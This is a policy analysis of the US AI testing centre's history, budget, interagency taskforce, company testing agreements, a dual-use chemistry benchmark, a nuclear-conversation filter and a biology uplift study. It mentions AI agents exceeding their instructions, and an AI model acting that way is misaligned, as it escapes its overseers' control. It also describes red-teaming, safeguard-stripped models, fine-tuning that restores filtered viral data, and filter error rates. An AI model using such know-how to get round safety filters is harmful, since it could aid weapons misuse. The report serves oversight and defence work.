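The United States has a body much like AISI, with about an eighth of the budget. It gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The centre has to cover hacking, chemical weapons and foreign AI models as well as biology, so it borrows specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce.

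### One centre, three names

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order on AI. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it. Officials first planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, with largely the same duties, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports.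 A week earlier, however, he had told an awards ceremony that companies needed somewhere to have their models checked, adding "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The biological work continued after the change. Commerce told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The word "demonstrable" is a little awkward for biology, because nobody can safely run an experiment to demonstrate the worst risk. A sceptical official could use that word to justify cutting the biological work, although the same sentence lists biosecurity as a demonstrable risk.

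In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. CAISI then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For now the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The duties listed on NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

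The centre has no permanent director. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

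### Why a standards agency got the job

NIST specialises in measurement, not biological weapons. It develops ways to measure things so that different laboratories get the same answer. AI testing badly needs this, because two competent teams can give the same model quite different scores if one is better at eliciting its capabilities.

NIST also writes voluntary standards with industry and does not regulate AI companies, so a developer can show it the weaknesses of an unreleased model without much fear that the agency will later fine it. The intelligence agencies know far more about who wants a weapon, but a company with customers worldwide might hesitate to give them its newest model. These are probably the main reasons for choosing NIST, and they resemble the case for keeping Britain's Chem-Bio team out of the defence ministry.

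The drawback is that a standards agency has to get its knowledge of weapons from somebody else. Biden's executive order also asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department delivered its report to the White House in April 2024. According to Axios' *DHS*, the report concluded that AI lowers the barrier to experiments in designing new molecules, which raises the risk that hostile people will plan and carry out attacks. It also found that some chemical and biological AI models of the time failed often or produced false information.

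Those technical findings are now out of date, but the department's point about organisation has held up better. It said that access to the relevant expertise was "inconsistent", so industry, government and academia had to keep talking to each other.

### Who belongs to TRAINS

The centre announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on 20 November 2024 to carry out part of a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members. The last column of the table is an inference, because NIST says only that each member will lend its expertise, technical infrastructure and resources.

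| Department | Bodies that NIST named | Likely use in a biological assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | The centre itself, as chair | Access to models, test methods, relations with developers |
| Defense | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office; National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence on hostile groups, secure computers |
| Energy | Ten national laboratories | Weapons science, computing power, secure sites |
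| Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Assessments of weapons threats, protection of critical infrastructure |
| Health and Human Services | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Virology, laboratory methods, knowledge of normal research |

The taskforce's members agreed to jointly develop new tests, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. Their agenda covers biology, nuclear and radiological security, chemical weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

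The NIH is the only founding member whose main work is biology. Its scientists can judge whether a model's advice goes beyond what a student would get from a helpful colleague, which a weapons specialist may not be able to do. But the NIH funds medical research and has no particular expertise in weapons. The Defense Department's named members were an AI office and a signals intelligence agency, rather than the laboratories that work on biological defence. NIST wrote "including" before their names, so military biologists may have taken part from the start.

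By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. The founding list contains five departments, or eight bodies if one counts the Defense and Homeland Security departments separately from their agencies and leaves out the Energy laboratories. Depending on the count, TRAINS might have doubled in size or gained only a few members. NIST did not name the new participants.

The centre can call meetings, but it cannot order the NSA to lend it an analyst. Even this is more than Britain has in public, since AISI and Dstl have no published agreement on how they work together. Some taskforce members do cooperate, and in October 2026 the centre, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). There is no comparable public document on biology.

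### Borrowing experts and hiring them

A virologist borrowed from another department brings access to a laboratory and colleagues, and usually already has a security clearance, so the centre avoids the months of vetting that delay recruits in Britain. The centre can also borrow a rare specialist, such as an expert in how particles spread through air, for a few days instead of paying a salary all year. A department that helped with an assessment will also find it harder to ignore the result.

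The main problem with borrowed staff is that they have other jobs. In an epidemic, the NIH would want its virologists back, just as UKHSA would in Britain. Borrowed staff also learn less about AI. People learn to recognise fluently written mistakes by reading model answers every week, and staff who join only two exercises a year have to relearn this each time.

The centre also needs its own biologists to make good use of those at other agencies. If an Energy Department laboratory considers a model's advice dangerous and the NIH considers it ordinary, the chair has to decide which is right, or at least explain the disagreement to cabinet secretaries. The chair cannot do either well without knowing some virology.

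The AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, puts the centre in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have biological expertise. It also tells agencies, including NIST and the centre, to make recruiting leading AI researchers a priority. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed this but, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, wanted the recruits to know both AI and biology. She pointed out that the plan's section on training workers is about people who build AI infrastructure, such as electricians.

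The American centre's budget limits how many specialists it can hire. At the British package of about £123,300 for a Level 5 recruit, a team of twenty would cost roughly £2.5 million ($3.3 million) a year. That is a third of the centre's budget, before any spending on computing time, and American specialists may well expect more pay. Five biologists at the same rate would cost about $830,000 a year. A permanent group of that size, with TRAINS supplying the rarer skills, looks like a sensible minimum. Relying on TRAINS alone would save money, but it would leave the centre in much the same position as Britain's taskforce in 2023, which bought biological expertise it could not easily check.

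### The company agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can test models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can assess capabilities that the safeguards might hide. Officials from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS.

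The agreements also support testing in classified settings, although the centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The centre probably runs the unclassified tests itself and arranges access for agencies that can do the classified ones, such as the Energy Department with its laboratories. A classified test can use questions based on intelligence, but, as in Britain, the developer may then not learn why a result matters.

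By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. If it began in August 2024, when it signed its first agreements, it completed about two a month. At that pace, most of the evaluations must have been question sets and agent tasks rather than long trials with people. NIST gives no breakdown by subject, so anywhere from a handful to all of them could have been biological.

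Nearly all of this is voluntary. A company may decline to sign an agreement, and one that has signed may supply the ordinary version of a model instead of the unrestricted one. The government can also renegotiate the terms, as it did with the 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer told of a dangerous weakness does not have to fix it or delay the release. The centre can test open-weight models without permission, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

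An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for early access, which does not cover biology. As Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains, developers may submit a model to the government and, if officials designate it a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the NSA decides which models to designate, based on their hacking ability. NIST is only consulted on the scheme's design. The order also states that it must not be read as allowing compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

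The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the text, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests assess offensive cyber capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A model that could guide a novice through virology but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the scheme and be tested only under the centre's own agreements.

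In cyber security, the United States has given an established technical agency the deciding role and the newer civilian body an advisory one. It has made no similar arrangement for biology. This may change, because the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump set up in October, has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects that include biosecurity.

### DualChem and the use of outside test builders

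The centre also works with companies on tests. In autumn 2026, Scale AI, an American company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. A benchmark is a standard set of questions that testers can give to many models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks tended to ask for something plainly harmful, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that either a chemist or a poisoner might ask.

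Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The best models are therefore better than the typical one, but a two-point gap between rivals could easily be due to chance.

The scores are less informative about danger. A score of 67% would be alarming if professional chemists averaged 40%, but much less so if a novice with a search engine could score 60%. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, but only a trial with novices could measure that.

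Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Answering is not necessarily wrong, since most people who ask such questions have good reasons. Sehwag expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed a lot from the experts'. If these results hold up, the models' refusals are a poor guide to which requests are dangerous.

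DualChem cannot replace a biological test. A commenter on *It's time we took chem out of chem-bio*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a pathogen can multiply by spreading from person to person, while most chemical attacks depend on how much of the substance the attacker makes and releases. The skills differ too, because a chemist does not have to keep a culture alive for weeks. According to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, the government chose to start with chemistry.

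The government mainly gains capacity from such a partnership. Scale already employs people to write and check questions, which a centre with $10 million a year would struggle to do. Scale and the centre work under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and a company do research together. Scale has kept the questions private.

One risk is that Scale sells evaluation services to private companies as well as governments, so a developer whose model did badly could also be a customer. Another is that staff move between companies. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who wrote about novice uplift in biology while at Scale, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. The move is not improper, but a person who joins a developer may remember a good deal about how a private test works.

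Scale would also like to sell more tests. Fenkell called DualChem a possible "blueprint" and said the company could build tests like it "over and over again" in any field the government chose. Scale therefore has some reason to prefer tests that are quick to produce, such as question sets, even where the government most needs an expensive laboratory trial. Fenkell accepts that officials must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. To do that properly, the centre needs its own copy of the questions and marking scheme, and at least one expert who can tell when an answer is wrong.

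DualChem will also need replacements. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND analysis by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer useful for assessing the newest models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. The analysis used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Models can still improve on DualChem, but if the best score rises to 95%, the government will have to pay for harder questions or find another partner willing to write them.

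### Should the centre test biological AI models?

The centre's agreements are with companies that make general-purpose models. Several American groups want it to test specialised biological models too, and in October 2024 the centre asked the public how to assess them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) proposed starting with models whose developers claim worrying capabilities, models trained on highly sensitive biological data, and models that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The last criterion is crude, since small models can be dangerous, but it is easy to apply. Training Evo 2, a model that designs genetic sequences, took 2.25 × 10^24 operations, more than twenty times the threshold.

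Biological models may make the worst possible outcome worse, which is the best argument for testing them. A chatbot might help someone make a known pathogen for which doctors already have treatments. Hopkins argues that a biological model could design one that escapes those treatments or spreads more easily. University groups that build such models rarely have anyone to test for this. With a shared set of government tests, the groups would not each have to invent their own, and their results would be comparable.

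Some of the tests would be fairly cheap because biologists have already done the experiments. In deep mutational scanning, they make many slightly altered versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. A tester can compare a model's predictions for viral proteins with these measurements. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, did this with two versions, one of them trained without potentially dangerous viral sequences. That version was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but about as good with other proteins. The Johns Hopkins researchers point to 217 existing sets of such measurements that the centre could turn into a standard safety test.

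The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also wants the centre to lead this work, with support from TRAINS and allied institutes. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that users of the first Evo model could restore, by fine-tuning, the harmful viral data that its developers had left out. AISI later found the same weakness in this kind of filtering. The centre would therefore have to test what a model can do after modification as well as at release.

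There are good reasons for caution about having the centre test biological models. Its mandate refers to "commercial" systems and "private sector" developers, while many biological models come from universities and non-profit institutes, so the mandate might need to be wider. These groups often publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them if a test finishes a month later. A government test suite that identifies which models are best at improving viruses would also be useful to an attacker, so the centre would have to guard it. Above all, biological models differ so much from each other that the Johns Hopkins researchers themselves call automated testing across the whole field a challenge.

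Cost is the most common objection, and CSIS noted in 2025 that the administration was proposing to cut the budgets of both NIST and the centre. Hopkins reasonably replies that only a very small number of biological models currently deserve the centre's attention, and that it should concentrate on those that could contribute to a pandemic instead of running dozens of tests for lesser harms. Somebody could choose these models by reading what the developers say about their data and methods, without running the models.

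On balance, the centre should test a few of these models each year if it hires at least one person who understands them, but it should not promise to cover the field. To assess designs that it cannot judge from existing data, it would probably need secure laboratories and computers belonging to other members of TRAINS.

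## American weapons laboratories and classified testing of AI models

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, ten of which belong to TRAINS. Three of these, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the weapons and tries to prevent their spread to others. In 2024 the NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in a top secret setting, and it later helped the company build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. This work is the clearest precedent for classified testing of AI models in biology, but differences between the two fields make it hard to copy.

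### What the laboratories already have

Many scientists at the weapons laboratories already hold security clearances, so they can start classified work immediately, while a recruit to the British team may wait months for vetting.

The laboratories also have secure computers. A question typed into a commercial chatbot goes to machines outside the government's control, so a question based on intelligence could reveal that intelligence. A laboratory can avoid this by running the model on its own machines. Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025 and then put OpenAI's reasoning models on it, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). It did this for research, but testers could use the same arrangement.

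A new team would take longest to acquire knowledge of weapons. The three American weapons laboratories each hold data that they cannot easily share, even with one another. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how they trained a prototype model together. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data and shared only the weights, the numbers that represent what a model has learned. Software averaged the three sets of weights, and the laboratories trained again from the result. This required AI engineers whom the laboratories trust with secret data, and AISI has spent two years looking for such engineers.

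Some company staff also have security clearances. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models, with cleared OpenAI researchers reviewing some of the uses. An American official can therefore explain a classified concern to someone at the company, which a British official usually can't. But a laboratory that relies on a company's models every day may judge them less strictly.

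The laboratories' strength in biology is less obvious. Los Alamos has a Bioscience Division, but the two people Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent to TRAINS were an applied research psychologist and the head of its generative AI programme, according to the laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024). They are well placed to study how people use a model, but they would presumably have to ask colleagues about pathogens.

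### How the NNSA and Anthropic shared a test

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff posed as attackers and tried to get the models to help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not disclose what they found, including whether Claude ever gave them anything useful.

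After about a year, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build the filter. The NNSA could not explain exactly which details make an answer dangerous, because the explanation would be classified, and Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations, because it had to protect their privacy. Anthropic says that dealing with these restrictions was harder than the technical work.

The NNSA and Anthropic worked around this in stages. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept its classification level low enough to share with Anthropic, which used it to build the filter. The NNSA also supplied some example prompts, from which Anthropic generated a larger set of artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless. The set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing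 a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the filter had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the filter and repeated the process.

This works because an official can say that a label is wrong without saying why. Somebody with enough labelled examples could still begin to guess where the secret boundary lies, so the NNSA had to choose its examples carefully.

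### What the filter's scores show

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the results that August. The filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic says the filter labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, but calls the test preliminary.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous, because all the errors were missed dangerous prompts, so 5.2% of the dangerous prompts must equal 3.8% of the whole set. If there were 300 prompts in all, about 219 were dangerous, of which the filter missed 11, and only about 81 were harmless. A filter that makes no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

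That uncertainty matters because harmless conversations are far more common in real use. When Anthropic ran the filter on a share of Claude's traffic, it flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that only discussed news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The filter also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But the testers were deliberately writing alarming prompts, and a real attacker would try to sound like a student. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

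Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American policy research body, doubts that the filter does anything. She has a background in nuclear safety, and argues that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, it has none to reveal. The weapons laboratories' experience partly supports her. Siva Rajamanickam, who led the shared-model project at Sandia, said that commercial models often answer the NNSA's questions poorly because they have not seen the laboratories' data. But the NNSA presumably asks about sophisticated modern weapons, and someone trying to build a crude one needs to know much less. A model might also combine public facts into a dangerous answer. The filter probably adds a little protection now, and would add more if models became better at combining such facts.

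### Secret from birth, or open by default

American law already covers the danger of combining public facts. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment anyone produces it, even a student working from library books. Other information becomes secret only if an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how the government used the Act in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used publicly available information, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. A judge granted a preliminary injunction.

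Zhang and Henderson think a chatbot's answer could break the same law, and that an open-weight model might be restricted data if people could extract nuclear secrets from it. Their reading is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts.

Anthropic needed the NNSA because of the Act. A company cannot safely write its own marking scheme for questions about bomb design, because passing on a correct one might be illegal. The government therefore provides help that the company could not lawfully buy elsewhere.

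For much of a biological assessment, a team with security clearances has no special advantage over SecureBio or a good university department. A company that wants to test its model's knowledge of virology can hire a virologist, who can write most of the questions from journals and textbooks. Biologists normally share their work openly, and Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) argue in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* that most biological data should stay open.

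A cleared team's advantage comes mainly in the last steps, turning a pathogen into a weapon and releasing it. Hanke and colleagues point out that non-experts can hardly judge whether a model's instructions for these steps are accurate, because much of the relevant information is classified, and that few people can judge this. A cleared team can also read the relevant intelligence.

Nuclear and biological weapons also differ in their physical barriers. Someone with a perfect bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely, so a mistake by the nuclear filter need not be disastrous. Many pathogens exist in nature, and people can grow them with common equipment. A lack of skill therefore stops more would-be attackers in biology than in nuclear weapons, which makes it more important to control what a model teaches about biology, even though much of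 the subject is already public.

### Why a biological filter is harder to draw

A student of reactor engineering rarely needs to know how to design a warhead, so the NNSA could write a list that separates the two subjects fairly well. In biology, the same experiment often serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. A vaccine researcher may need to know which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, and so may someone who wants to defeat the vaccine.

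Hanke and colleagues suggest a narrow definition of sensitive data. The data must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or could be modified to cause one. It must also concern a worrying property, such as how the pathogen spreads, how it evades immunity or treatment, or how someone could get its DNA past the companies that screen orders. This is better than a list of forbidden pathogens because it leaves nearly all of biology open. A vaccine researcher may still need data that meets both conditions, and under the proposal would apply for access and show a legitimate need. That process is workable for a database, but a chatbot's filter has to allow or block a request within seconds, usually without information about who is asking.

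Even an accurate filter would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 in every million biology conversations come from people who want to make a weapon, and that a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 19 of the 20, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations, so about one flag in 500 would be correct. If the filter blocked everything it flagged, it would obstruct thousands of students and scientists. If it instead sent flagged conversations for review, as in the nuclear case, a second check could clear many of the harmless ones, but the reviewers would need to know enough biology to spot the 19.

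A team with security clearances could help most by writing warning signs for the last steps of making a weapon, which have fewer innocent uses than the earlier ones. It could help much less with earlier steps, such as growing a virus or altering its genes, because it could not use classified knowledge to tell what a user intends.

### From presidential order to voluntary arrangement

The Biden administration treated nuclear threats differently from chemical and biological ones. In October 2024 a White House memorandum, NSM-25, told the Energy Department to seek to develop rapid testing of AI models for nuclear risks within 120 days, using restricted data where necessary. The department then had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. For chemical and biological threats, the White House asked only for a roadmap for classified evaluations within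 210 days and a pilot project within 270. It also wanted safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons, a concern that is also an argument against moving the British team into Dstl.

The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page on its national security work, describes a similar split, in which the NNSA leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models and the department "coordinates" assessments of chemical and biological threats. The NNSA is in effect the technical authority for the nuclear part, but the biological part had no such leader because NSM-25 divided it among the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's evaluation centre. It was not obvious whose view would prevail if they disagreed about a model, which is also a weakness of the British arrangement.

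The biological roadmap and pilot were due in the spring and summer of 2025, after President Trump took office, and it is unclear whether the department completed either. Trump cancelled NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it slowed the adoption of AI.

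The published text of the new memorandum does not require testing models for nuclear, chemical or biological risks. It directs the Energy Department and others to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming, but the stated purpose is to protect American AI from threats such as copying by foreign rivals. A classified annex, due by early September, may contain more. The laboratories can still test models under the evaluation centre's agreements with developers, which allow for classified work. But this testing is voluntary, so a laboratory director who is short of money can drop it more easily than a project the president has ordered.

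### What Los Alamos and OpenAI have produced

The laboratories' best documented biological work with an AI developer is the partnership between Los Alamos and OpenAI, announced in July 2024. In earlier tests, GPT-4 gave people mild help with written tasks related to biological threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). To extend this testing to physical laboratory work, OpenAI (2024) planned to have experts and novices carry out safe tasks with GPT-4o, which could process camera input and respond by voice. The tasks might include putting foreign genes into an organism, growing cells and separating them.

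The published study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller. It involved ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Over three days, each had to put a gene for proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin, into harmless *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin and prepare a sample for analysis. Anyone who failed could try once more.

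The last column of the table, calculated from the study's results, shows how often chance alone would favour the AI group by at least as much as in the study, if AI made no difference and the same number of people succeeded overall.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT | Due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 26% |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 50% |
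| Analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |

The results do not show whether AI gave participants useful help, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the study was too small for statistical significance. Observers also helped participants who got stuck, and the task was too easy to separate the groups well. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had said that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", which is a stronger claim than a study of ten people can support.

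The study's observations are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. They found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, though its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that developers could reduce misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. That might slow an attacker, but it would also frustrate new students who need the same instructions.

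Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance and record in detail where people go wrong. They also propose running a few large trials and turning the mistakes into quick tests for later models. The second idea is good, and the analysis of transcripts from the trial by Hong and colleagues shows how it could work. The first goes too far, because a government deciding whether to press for a delay needs to know roughly how large the effect is, and it cannot learn that from a detailed account of five people's mistakes.

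The study appeared 17 months after the announcement, by which time OpenAI had moved on from o1 to GPT-5. Los Alamos paid for it from its own research budget, and OpenAI supplied the models and some technical advice.

The published work did not require a weapons laboratory, because the bacteria were harmless, the method was standard and the participants needed no classified information. Active Site ran a trial with 15 times as many people in the same period. Los Alamos may have done more in secret, but its public results do not justify giving it the novice trials, which universities and non-profits can run at least as well. Its specialists with security clearances would be more useful grading answers that outside biologists cannot judge and writing a list of warning signs that companies are allowed to see.

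## How the American teams lost staff, leaders and public reporting

When a government scientist finds that an AI model is dangerous, someone with the power to act has to hear about it and understand it. In the United States, that person is usually in or near the White House. After January 2025, the White House lost most of its biosecurity specialists. In 2026, CAISSI, the centre that tests the models, lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments.

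### The White House biosecurity staff

The fullest account is a Washington Post report from August 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. Three former officials said that by the end of Joe Biden's term the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security. They coordinated the many agencies handling biological hazards and gave scientific guidance to top officials. The team shrank quickly after Donald Trump returned to office, and three former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

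The former officials withheld their names because they feared professional retaliation, so outsiders cannot check how they counted. "As many as 30" is a maximum, and even when nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity, some staff may have spent part of their time on it. But four former officials described the decline, and three of them had worked for both presidents, so they are hard to dismiss as Biden loyalists.

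The evidence for other losses is stronger. The newspaper reports as fact that the White House removed all the staff of its pandemic office, which was meant to lead the response to a major outbreak. Paul Friedrichs, the retired Air Force general who ran that office under Biden, said on the record that the cuts have "unquestionably" left the country less well prepared. He is not a neutral judge of his own office, but few people know better what it did. Reorganisations also broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and of the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. Two of the unnamed officials said that a health security unit in the National Security Council had also closed.

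Three of the former officials also said the White House filled the gap at various times with a junior fellow who had no security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two people from the CIA who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force doctor who had earlier advised the White House's medical staff.

A White House official, also unnamed, did not answer the newspaper's questions about staffing, but said that the administration had a "clear and ongoing" commitment to AI and biological safety and had been developing policy for over a year. The official also called Biden's policy on screening DNA orders inadequate, despite all the staff who had worked on it. That is a fair point as far as it goes, since having thirty people work on a policy does not guarantee that it will be strong.

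The White House began to rebuild in the spring of 2026, when it revived the pandemic office as Ebola spread in Africa. Officials' interest in AI risks grew at about the same time, mainly because new models had proved good at hacking. OpenAI then briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to a person familiar with the meetings. In August, Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. None of these reports includes the number of biologists the White House has hired. Briefings from OpenAI are useful, but without its own specialists the White House cannot check what the company tells it about its products.

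Critics were still dissatisfied in the autumn. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore White House capacity. At the end of October, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately. Both are opinion pieces, so they are better evidence of dissatisfaction than of staff numbers.

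The rest of the government seems to have lost less. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell only slightly in Trump's first year, although the administration has proposed further cuts. In July 2025 OpenAI could still gather more than 50 government experts at its headquarters to discuss biological defence. The agencies therefore still had experts, but the White House had hardly any staff to consult them.

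### CAISSI's budget, directors and reports

The centre is short of money. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said that expert testers can easily earn more in private companies, and that he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase some of AISI's staff also use.

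The committee had already unanimously approved a bill that would put the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre would need. The British institute gets roughly $80 million, judging by an Associated Press comparison. Even the smaller increase would easily pay for a few permanent biologists. But bills of this kind normally only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

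It is harder to establish what happened to the centre's leadership and its reports. The main accounts are a June Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*; an October story from The Information, which CNA relayed; and the AP's report of 8 November.

| When in 2026 | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
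| About April | Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre | One unnamed Commerce official, in CNA |
| April | The White House removed a new director within days | Hindustan Times and Associated Press, both as fact |
| By June | The White House had the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Unnamed people, in Hindustan Times |
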